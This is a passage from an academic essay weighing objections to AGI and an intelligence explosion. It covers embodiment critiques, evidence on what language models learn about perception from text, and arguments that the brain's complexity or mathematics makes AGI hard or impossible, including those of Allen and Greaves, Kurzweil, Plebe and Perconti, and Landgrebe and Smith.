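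The regress was a serious problem for programs that relied on handwritten facts, but it is less serious for systems that learn. If somebody tells a current language model that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, it will treat the allergy as a reason to bet on another horse, although no programmer wrote a rule about allergies. Dreyfus could reply that the model learned what matters from people with bodies. If so, a machine can benefit from human bodies without having one, and its builders don't need to describe one.

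### Brooks's robots

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Rodney Brooks (1990) proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system must connect to the physical world through sensors and motors. Earlier robots built an internal model of a room and planned a route through it. The robots Brooks built in the late 1980s kept checking their sensors instead, because he believed that "the world is its own best model".

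Brooks built the control programs in layers, each linking sensors to movement. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance. Allen moved in the direction of the sum of these forces. Another layer made it wander at random, and a third sent it towards distant places, while the lowest layer kept preventing collisions.

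Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from office desks. The parts of its program that produced its behaviour did not send messages to each other. One part drove the robot up to a can. The arm started searching when its sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, even though its program had no instructions for being handed one.

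Brooks also argued from evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Humans have therefore existed for less than a tenth of one per cent of the history of life. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can move around and react. But the time a trait took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Evolution was not directed towards reasoning, which may have appeared late because few animals would have gained enough from it to outweigh the disadvantages of a large brain.

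Critics doubted that the method would extend to human intelligence. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that creatures without concepts are limited in what they can do. Dreyfus compared the robots to ants because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later worked on a humanoid robot called Cog, but Dreyfus said the project achieved none of its goals. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students and maintained that the project had been making progress.

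Brooks accepted that evidence would have to decide whether intelligence requires physical grounding, and he dismissed typed input and output as ungrounded. Language models began with typed input and output, and they have become far more general than any robot developed from Herbert. This is strong evidence against physical grounding as a requirement for intelligence, though it may still be good advice for robot builders.

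### Heylighen's reply to Chalmers

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen uses embodiment to argue against the singularity. He argues that intelligence depends on a rich flow of information between the senses, the muscles and the outside world, so it could not arise in a closed system. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

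Chalmers answers that if a body and a culture are crucial, engineers can supply them by giving the machine a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings. This might take longer, so Chalmers allows an extra century in a rough estimate of when brain emulation might succeed. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers replies that Heylighen's only reason for this is that values need a rich environment, and that a machine could have one.

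Heylighen is probably right about a machine with no connection to anything outside itself, but an AI system that uses the internet has such a connection. To go further, the critics need to specify whether a body is necessary for learning concepts, for thinking with them afterwards, or only for physical work.

### What models learn about the physical world from text

If learning concepts requires a body, a model trained only on text should contain little information about how colours look or where things are. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tests this with colour. It uses data in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, and focuses on the 18 most common names. It then compares three language models' representations of these words with a standard map of colour, on which the distance between two colours reflects how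 different they look to people.

The models' representations partly matched the map. In one test, the researchers ranked pairs of colours by similarity in a model and on the map. On a scale where 0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation between the rankings reached 0.26 for the model BERT when it processed the words in ordinary sentences. In another test, they fitted a linear formula that predicted a sample's position on the map from the model's representations of its names. The formula explained up to 76 per cent of the variation for BERT, once the score for randomly shuffled colours was subtracted. Simple counts of which words occur near each other scored 70 to 72 per cent on the same test, so much of the structure of colour is present in ordinary patterns of word use.

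Direction words give a similar result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew a small grid in text and gave GPT-3 a few examples of words such as "left" and "north". After seeing what one word meant in the grid, the largest models could often work out related words. This suggests that the relations between directions in the models matched those in the grid.

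Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models. They put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded each model's internal activity. They then fitted a formula to all the objects except one and used it to predict the position of the one left out. In six of the models, the best predictions had a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

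The map was faint or absent when the sentences concerned other subjects, such as an object's age or name. The researchers found little trace of it in the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, yet that model placed over 70 per cent of the objects within one degree of their true positions when asked for their coordinates. A model can therefore locate stars accurately without having a map that researchers can easily find, and it is unclear what the maps contribute when they exist.

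In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published PIQA, a test of reasoning about physical causes. Each question describes a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, and offers two methods, only one of which would work. People chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time and the best models about 77 per cent, while guessing would score 50. Later that year GPT-3, which had learned only from text, scored about 83 per cent, though some of the questions may have been in its training data. Text evidently contains a good deal of practical physics, but choosing between two descriptions of a task is much easier than carrying it out.

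#### Where text falls short

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models' ratings were closest to people's on qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on sensory qualities, and least close on qualities involving movement. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the researchers work, GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, resembled people more than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not. But GPT-4 was also newer and stronger than GPT-3.5, so images may not account for the whole improvement.

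Other results make it doubtful that language models fall short simply because they lack senses. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) reports that models with vision did no better than comparable text-only models at judging sensory contrasts. Both had accuracy between 50 and 70 per cent. Low scores also do not always mean that a model lacks the knowledge. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), sensory cues in a prompt brought text-only models' representations closer to those of models that process images or sound. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites evidence that further training on some of the human ratings, which involves no sensing, also improves a model's judgements.

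In *Language writ large*, Harnad still maintains that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that they succeed because language at a very large scale has constraints of its own, which a model can exploit. This explanation is consistent with the first two steps of the embodiment argument but not with the third, because it implies that a system could solve problems without having concepts that are meaningful in Harnad's sense.

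### People with severe impairments from birth

People who have lacked a sense or the use of their limbs since birth also show how much of a body a learner needs. In a 2021 study by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, people born blind agreed less with sighted people about the colours of particular objects, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought two examples of a natural kind, such as bananas, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were. The blind participants had evidently learned a theory of colour from conversation, much as a language model might learn one from text.

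Movement also seems dispensable. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. They recognised, predicted and remembered other people's arm movements as well as anyone else, although they had never been able to make those movements.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a more extreme case, a woman he called Madeleine. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, even to read Braille. Other people had read to her throughout her life, and at sixty she was highly intelligent and well read. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited her as evidence that common sense does not depend on an active body. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine could still share other people's world to some extent, because she had feelings and a body with an inside and an outside, and others could move that body around.

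Dreyfus's answer is fair, but it greatly weakens the requirement for a body. A learner that needs only some sensation and a place in the world does not need a body that sees, walks and handles tools. Heylighen's emphasis on bandwidth is also hard to reconcile with the fact that blind children receive far less sensory information than sighted children and still develop normal intelligence. Such cases cannot show that a mind could develop with no body at all, because all the people involved have bodies. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that people acquire concepts both through the senses and from language alone, and the two sources seem able to compensate for each other to a surprising degree.

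### Acting without a body

A critic could accept that machines can learn concepts from text but still argue that thinking requires constant interaction with the world. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni accepted the need for interaction but denied that it had to be physical. He proposed "softbots", programs that live in an operating system or database and act by issuing commands. A softbot searching for a file has to plan with incomplete information and change its plan when a command fails. Researchers can therefore study these problems in a real environment without having to maintain a robot.

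In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well without it. They say the other three need an environment that responds consistently to what the system does, but this environment can be digital. They imagine a language model that has to earn a certain sum of money online. It could sell code or data processing, measure which work pays best, and ask a human assistant to pass identity checks.

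The assistant means the example is not fully disembodied, but every idea has to come from the machine, which is what matters for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan are less convincing when they concede that physical intuition may require a body but deny that intelligence needs physical intuition. Engineers rely on it, and a machine that designs better computers will have to reason about heat and materials. A better reply is that calculation, simulation and records of past experiments can replace much of this intuition, as they already do for human engineers who design things too small to see or touch.

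*Glamour muscles* (2023) defends embodiment by redefining it. It argues that a body matters because a living thing constantly maintains and changes it and resists destruction. Moving through space is not enough, so some programs might be more embodied than a walking robot. But if a program can be embodied without a physical body, the need for embodiment is no longer an objection to intelligence in software.

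### Robots and Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued, much as Brooks did, that people find seeing and walking easy because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems difficult only because people are bad at it.

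Moravec's paradox is that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and the reverse. It largely no longer holds for perception, since computers now recognise faces, speech and objects very well. It has lasted longer for movement, and a lack of data may explain this better than evolution does. The internet contains trillions of words but very few records of the forces in somebody's fingers as they tie a shoelace. The paradox also depends on which tasks people compare, since adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and forecasting a war is hard for both.

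Robotics researchers have tried to make up for the lack of robot data by starting with models already trained on text and images from the web. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) turned such a model into a robot controller by representing the robot's movements as text. Asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, it picked up a rock. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier system without that training. RT-2 used the movements in its robot data in new ways, but it did not learn any new movements from the web.

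Video can help too. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The model could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never encountered. The same year, a robot controlled by Physical Intelligence's π0.5 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes new to it. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe.

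A robot's poor performance is weak evidence that its software lacks intelligence. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried the household robot NEO in October 2025, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even though a person was controlling it remotely. The delay therefore came from the robot's hands, sensors and controls, not from a lack of intelligence.

### An intelligence explosion in software

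The evidence suggests that a machine can learn concepts without a body, and more strongly that it can think without one. The embodiment argument still holds for physical work, and text may also give a machine a poor grasp of touch and movement. Neither limitation would stop a program from improving its own algorithms, because it can write code and test it on existing computers without a body.

Physical work could still limit how far and how fast the improvement goes. Once a program has found most of the gains available on its existing computers, it will need more chips and electricity, and somebody will have to build the factories and power stations to supply them. Some questions in chip design can also be settled only by making a chip and measuring it. People could do all this under the machine's direction, as the assistant does in Ma and Narayanan's example, but physical processes such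 as the setting of concrete would take just as long. An explosion that depended on human workers would look somewhat like Heylighen's Global Brain, although the people in it might contribute mainly manual labour.

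## Whether the brain's complexity sets the difficulty of the task

Premise 4 of the argument for separability is that algorithms, data and hardware can produce superior problem-solving without a theory of the brain. Critics usually start from the brain's complexity. Some expect neuroscience to take so long that no singularity can be near. Others think mathematics can never describe a brain well enough for anyone to build its equal. Both assume that a generally intelligent machine would have to reproduce the brain's processes. Without that assumption, we can't infer how hard AGI is to build from how hard the brain is to understand.

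### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the essay "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. It was a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity by about 2045. Kurzweil believed that technical progress accelerates. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he expected the 21st century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

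Allen and Greaves replied that a singularity would need far better software as well as faster computers, and that nobody could write this software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because, according to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, scientists who study a natural system in more depth usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". Their main example was the brain, because each closer look had revealed more variation among its neurons. They thought a singularity was possible but would be "a very long time coming".

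AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, an outline of the essay, lists three ways to obtain the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Defenders of separability want to do the last. Allen and Greaves doubted that this would work because AI researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of narrow areas and then tried to combine them, whereas children start with general knowledge of the world and refine it later. This was a fair description of AI in 2011, but it counted only against the method of combining narrow systems. Developers have since reversed the order by training language models on text about almost every subject and specialising them afterwards, without needing a theory of child development.

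Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, defended duplication instead, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Koene made the same argument against Bray. Allen and Greaves had argued that simulation does require understanding, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports. They said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let a programmer simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how the parts work together. A static diagram is indeed too little, but the programmer could add measurements of how each muscle and feather behaves without having a theory of flight.

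### Kurzweil's argument from the genome

Kurzweil's main argument against people who call the brain too complicated is that its design has to fit into the human genome, which takes up about 800 million bytes. Much of the genome consists of repeated sequences, so Kurzweil estimated that lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). Edge's *One Half an Argument* instead gives 23 million bytes, which is less than Microsoft Word, and Kurzweil's *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gives 30 to 100 million.

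An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. Kurzweil estimated that a list of them would contain a million times as much data as the genome, so the genome cannot hold such a list. Instead, the genome specifies processes that start with random connections and then organise themselves. He concluded that the brain's design is about a billion times simpler than the brain.

Science 2.0's *After Singularity Music Quality Will Be Even Crappier* objects that a sequence is not unimportant just because it appears in several places. This is mistaken as a criticism of lossless compression, which records every copy and can restore the original exactly. The problem is that most copies have mutated and no longer match, so programs designed to compress DNA shrink the human genome by only about a fifth. Kurzweil's figure is easier to defend using a 2014 estimate by Chris Rands and colleagues that natural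 selection preserves only 8.2 per cent of the human genome, which would be about 66 million bytes.

A byte count also leaves out the cellular machinery that reads the genome. Cells turn genes into proteins, which fold and interact according to physical laws that the genome does not encode. The biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil over this in 2010, although both agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone. A programmer might need far more than 50 million bytes if the program had to include this chemistry, or far fewer if there were a substitute for it.

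Even a short design may be hard to discover. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, so there are 2^400,000,000 possible designs of that length, and knowing the length does not help identify which ones work.

Kurzweil's argument does show that a fairly simple procedure can produce an enormously complicated brain. Likewise, a learning algorithm that takes up a few pages of code can produce a neural network with billions of weights that no engineer wrote. So even if a machine had to be as complicated as a brain, its builders would not have to understand or specify all of that complexity.

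Kurzweil's primary thesis, he wrote in a comment in *Singularity Hypotheses*, was that people were making exponential gains in reverse-engineering the brain's methods and could use those methods in machines. He and Allen disagreed about how fast neuroscience would advance, but both expected intelligent machines to depend on it.

### Whether complexity is evidence of difficulty

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that the brain's complexity does not imply that transformative AI is hard to build. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Evolution tends to produce complicated, mysterious and efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well. The brain would therefore look much the same whether or not engineers could build transformative AI from a simple neural network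 ten times the brain's size.

Bayes' rule makes the reasoning precise:

P(hard | complex) / P(easy | complex) = [P(hard) / P(easy)] × [P(complex | hard) / P(complex | easy)]

Suppose someone starts with even odds that artificial general intelligence is hard to engineer. They believe that evolution would certainly produce a complex brain if the engineering problem were hard, and would do so 99 per cent of the time if it were easy. Learning that the brain is complex should then raise their odds that the problem is hard from 1 to only about 1.01.

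The 99 per cent figure is the disputable part of the argument. Birds support a high figure, because much of a bird's complexity serves growth, repair and reproduction, which an aeroplane does without. Some of the brain's complexity surely serves similar purposes. But if someone thinks most of it contributes directly to intelligence, they should think such complexity less likely if intelligence were easy to build, which makes the brain better evidence of difficulty. The argument also gives no positive reason to think that a simple design exists.

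In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes argues that builders need only the brain's main principles of learning, not a full explanation of how it works. His example of how hard a full explanation is to get is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that controls stomach movements in crustaceans. Researchers have a clear map of its connections, but Eve Marder's group still cannot fully explain how even some small parts of it work. If builders needed that kind of explanation for 86 billion human neurons, Allen and Greaves would have been too optimistic. Byrnes's approach would still involve copying from the brain, so it would require some neuroscience, though not a complete one.

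### The slowdown hypothesis

Plebe and Perconti (2012), in *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, turned an idea much like the complexity brake into a mathematical model. They doubted that machine intelligence would come quickly, but they did not think it was impossible and found none of the usual philosophical objections to it compelling. Their doubt rested on their view that AI's true aim "has never been intelligence, but the mind as a whole". By that standard, a successful machine would need emotions suited to its circumstances, moral judgement, a grasp of metaphor, and probably some kind of consciousness.

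Plebe and Perconti argue that investigating one mental process usually reveals others that a machine would also have to reproduce. For example, when Hubel and Wiesel discovered how cells in the cat's visual cortex respond to light, researchers saw the discovery as a first step towards artificial vision. Those cells later turned out to perform a small and relatively simple part of seeing.

The model gives each process a gap, which is 1 when research on it begins and shrinks towards 0 as machines improve. The total gap D at year t is

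D(t) = Σ e^(−(t − sᵢ)/a)

where sᵢ is the year in which research on process i began and a sets how slowly machines improve. The number of processes is (2φ)^(t/T), rounded up, with t/T rounded down to a whole number. New processes appear every T years, and φ is the fraction of existing processes that give rise to new ones.

In the chapter's first example, a = 25, T = 5 and φ = 0.6. The number of processes therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 every five years. After a century it reaches 1.2^20, or about 38.3, which rounds up to 39.

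| Year | Processes known | Total gap | Average gap per process | Gap measured against all 39 processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 39.0 |
| 50 | 7 | 3.9 | 0.55 | 35.9 |
| 75 | 16 | 7.8 | 0.49 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 39 | 17.7 | 0.45 | 17.7 |

The total gap grows nearly eighteenfold, even though machines in the model never get worse at anything, because researchers keep adding processes that machines have barely begun to learn. For the same reason, the average gap levels off a little below one half, although the gap for the oldest process is only 0.02 after a century. The last column counts all 39 processes from the start, including those not yet discovered, and by that measure the gap falls by more than half. Plebe and Perconti acknowledge that D covers only the processes known at the time, and they give a version of the equation for a complete list, but nobody knows what such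 a list would contain.

The factor 2φ also fits its description poorly. If 60 per cent of processes each give rise to one new process and all the old ones remain, the number should grow by a factor of 1.6 every five years, not 1.2. After a century there would be about 12,000 processes instead of 38. A factor of 1.2 would be right if 60 per cent of processes split in two and the rest disappeared.

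Plebe and Perconti also tried more favourable assumptions, in which branching becomes less frequent and later discoveries matter less. They weighted process i by 1/i^b, with b at 0.9 or 0.8, and found that the total gap stayed around 1 instead of growing. But this result depends on b being below 1. If b is greater than 1, the importance of new processes shrinks faster than their number grows, and the total gap falls towards zero even if branching never stops. Nobody has measured b, so the model cannot establish that AI progress will slow down.

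#### Yudkowsky's reply

In a reply printed after the chapter, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the hypothesis to mean that extra effort brings ever smaller gains in intelligence, and thought evolution contradicted this. Evolution took something like a hundred times as long to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to modern humans.

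Yudkowsky accused Plebe and Perconti of inventing a plausible-sounding model without checking it against the history of evolution and technology. He argued that roughly constant effort has produced growing results in both. Once machines design machines, their output also feeds back into their own intelligence, so returns would have to fall sharply just past the human level to prevent an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared this feedback to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron releases 1.0006 new ones on average, the number of neutrons grows exponentially unless something absorbs them.

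The evolutionary evidence is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests, because the slowdown model describes scientists working through a growing list of mental processes and does not predict how fast brains evolve. Brooks used the same evolutionary timescale to argue that reasoning must be simple, and the timescale is no better a guide to engineering here. The point about feedback is stronger, because the slowdown equation leaves feedback out. A slowdown among human researchers does not show that machines would slow down in the same way, although feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion.

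#### The predictions compared with the record

Plebe and Perconti supported the model with a diagram of vision research that contains thirteen simulations, published between 1973 and 2007. They admitted that the choice was largely subjective, but they included only simulations that followed what neuroscientists knew about the corresponding brain process. This rule excluded programs that recognised objects in some other way, however well they worked.

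Computer vision researchers once followed a similar plan. As The Transmitter describes, they worked separately on tasks such as finding edges, inferring shape from shading and estimating motion, and intended to combine the results. Later networks learned both to recognise objects from labelled photographs and to carry out the intermediate steps during training, so their builders did not have to complete the subtasks first.

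The same happened with language. Plebe and Perconti wrote that no model in twenty years had matched what Jeffrey Elman achieved in 1990 with a network that had a vocabulary of only a few words. They concluded that progress would be slow because neuroscientists did not know how the brain processes language. Neuroscientists still cannot fully explain this, but Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that the products of AI algorithms "can seem eerily human".

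Plebe and Perconti judged systems such as Deep Blue and Watson unlikely to be steps towards general intelligence, for two reasons. The first was that these systems were highly specialised, and neither has since grown into a general system. The second was that their designers had paid no attention to how brains do the same tasks, so the systems could not benefit from progress in neuroscience. The success of language models counts against this second reason. They are the most general systems of 2026, and their designers also paid little attention to how brains handle language. Plebe and Perconti thought IBM's work on chips that imitate neurons was much more promising, but it has produced nothing as general.

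Plebe and Perconti did see a way around the slowdown. A singularity might need only the specialised skill of designing algorithms, which a machine could have without the rest of a mind. They dismissed the possibility because they knew of no artificial system that could design an algorithm. Their dismissal was too strong even in 2012, because in 1990 Danny Hillis had used simulated evolution to design a procedure that sorted 16 numbers with 61 comparisons, one more than the best that people had found. By 2025 and 2026 AI systems were designing algorithms that improved on the best human ones, so the exception is no longer hypothetical.

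### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) argues that the obstacle is mathematical and permanent. They even deny that anybody will ever build a machine with the general abilities of a crow. The main argument, with the book's own labels, is as follows.

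- A1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of humans.
- A2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system) in software.
- B1. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

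Therefore, AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a singularity is impossible. In their view, a machine that designed better machines would need people's help in the early stages, and only an AGI could persuade people to give it. They overlook owners who already want the machine to succeed and would need no persuading.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish several kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot produce it, and their example is controlled fusion that yields more energy than it consumes. It is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if a proof rules it out. For example, Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is mathematically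 impossible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university in Buffalo, examines the argument in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system and concentrates on the other premises.

#### Whether AGI requires emulation

Premise A2 is the assumption Landgrebe and Smith share with the other critics, and the argument fails without it. Rapaport answers it by distinguishing simulation from emulation, much like Sandberg and Bostrom. Two programs can sort the same list correctly by entirely different steps, so one can simulate the other without emulating it. Rapaport argues that most AI researchers want only to simulate cognition.

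Anyone emulating a brain would also have to choose whose brain to emulate, because there is no generic human brain. People vary widely in ability, and an AGI would only have to come within the human range. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to somebody who is right that no ladder can reach the moon but wrong that a ladder is the only way to get there, since rockets can reach it.

The general systems of 2026 count heavily against A2. They may still fall short of some definitions of AGI, but engineers have developed a wide range of intellectual abilities in them without emulating a nervous system. In the second edition of their book (2025), Landgrebe and Smith keep their core argument and extend it to language models, which they describe as pieces of mathematics that cannot think, feel or will. A singularity would depend more on what such models could do than on whether they think, feel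 or will.

#### Whether an emulation must predict

In support of B1 and B2, Landgrebe and Smith argue that any approximate model of a complex system will diverge exponentially from the real system. In a chaotic system, an initial error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λt), where λ is a positive number that depends on the system. If the error doubles every second, it is about a thousand times larger after ten seconds. This is a good reason to doubt that a model could predict what a particular person will say next week.

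But an intelligent machine does not have to predict what any particular person will do. A weather forecast becomes useless after a few weeks because small errors grow, yet the same program continues to simulate realistic weather. Likewise, an emulated engineer might say different things from the original but design equally good bridges. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard for emulation allows for this kind of divergence.

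Landgrebe and Smith also point out that complex systems are often non-Markovian, meaning their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. Engineers can often deal with this by including more of the past in the system's present state. A language model does this when it uses thousands of earlier words to choose the next one. Including more of the past requires more computation, but a long memory does not make modelling mathematically impossible.

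#### Whether mathematics rules out the model

To establish B2, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no possible mathematics could produce the required model. Rapaport distinguishes this logical "cannot" from an epistemic one, which means only that nobody currently knows how. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly rely on the limits of "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. They accept that mathematicians will invent new types, but reply that leading scientists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled out a revolution large enough to help. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. The book contains no proof like Turing's, which would assume that the model exists and derive a contradiction.

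The comparison with perpetual motion has the same weakness, because well-established physical laws forbid a perpetual motion machine, but nobody has identified a law that forbids AGI. Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith rely on a textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, who call such systems "algorithmic" and deny that they are incomprehensible.

One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples of mathematical impossibility, the n-body problem, shows how little such a result may limit engineers. The problem is to find a formula for the motion of several objects that attract one another by gravity, and no general closed formula exists for three or more. Engineers still send spacecraft to other planets by calculating the forces and positions step by step, with corrections along the way.

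Rapaport argues more broadly that every model leaves things out and is useful partly for that reason. A balloonist who had to track each molecule of gas would never take off. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue in the book, without relying on A2, that any machine, however it works, would have to cope with a world full of complex systems that no model can predict. But people have to cope with the same world, and if their partial knowledge is enough for general intelligence, a machine's could be too. To rebut this, a critic would need to identify something that people can do with partial knowledge and machines cannot.

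Landgrebe and Smith's best candidate is conversation. They thought it was impossible even to begin collecting the data a network would need to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport did not think language models had refuted them. In 2023 he believed that ChatGPT lacked real understanding, memory and reasoning, and that AGI would need to combine such programs with other methods. Language models have since become able to converse at length on almost any subject. Whether or not they understand what they write, this is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's claim about data.

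### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced general intelligence in humans without a theory of it or a model of the brain, by varying organisms and keeping those that reproduced. Hans Moravec and David Chalmers took this as evidence that people will build it too, since engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. Some people infer that designing an intelligence cannot be extremely hard, since evolution produced one blindly, and that engineers will therefore manage it somehow. Others propose to imitate evolution by running genetic algorithms, which vary programs and keep the best ones. Both versions assume that producing human intelligence was not extraordinarily difficult for evolution.

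Our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because of an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that asks the question will find that it evolved on its own planet, since nobody is around to ask on the others.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, and so should expect intelligence to evolve easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that this settles the question almost without evidence, which some people find objectionable. Under the main alternatives, the details of evolutionary history matter more. Intelligence in other lineages, such as crows and octopuses, is especially useful evidence because the selection effect guarantees only that our own ancestors became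 intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the specific ways in which intelligence could have been extremely hard to evolve. The argument should make people more confident that AGI is feasible, but does not prove it.

Repeating evolution on a computer would take a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom start with about 10^19 living insects and assign each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which gives 10^24 neurons. They multiply by ten to allow for other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes roughly 1,000 operations with a very simple model and over a million with a realistic one. They estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, though the assumptions they list put the lower end nearer 10^34.

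The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were improving tenfold about every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would add only 15 orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to be much more efficient than evolution, because much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that were reliably lethal. But they cannot say whether avoiding this waste would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

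Engineers built language models without repeating evolution. Backpropagation calculates which changes will help, while evolution depends on random changes that are kept or lost according to their results. Language models therefore required far less computation than even the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, though they were also trained on a vast amount of human writing, which evolution did not have.

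The argument from evolution shows that a search for a design can succeed without a theory of the result. Intelligence can therefore arise before anybody understands it, and the difficulty of explaining a brain is a poor measure of the difficulty of building an intelligence. The argument does not directly refute A2, because evolution produced brains, and Landgrebe and Smith could reply that living tissue can do what software cannot. It also does not establish how many designs other than brains would work.

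## Whether a simple abstract theory of intelligence can be enough

Evolution produced intelligence through a long and wasteful search. A mathematical theory of intelligence might let engineers skip most of that search. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, comes from a highly developed theory of this kind. The rule AIXI follows fits on one line and contains no psychology. If engineers could turn that rule into a working machine, premise 4 would need little further support.

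### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI predicts using every program that could have produced its experience so far. It needs each program's next output, but some programs run forever without producing any more output. Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general method can identify all of them.

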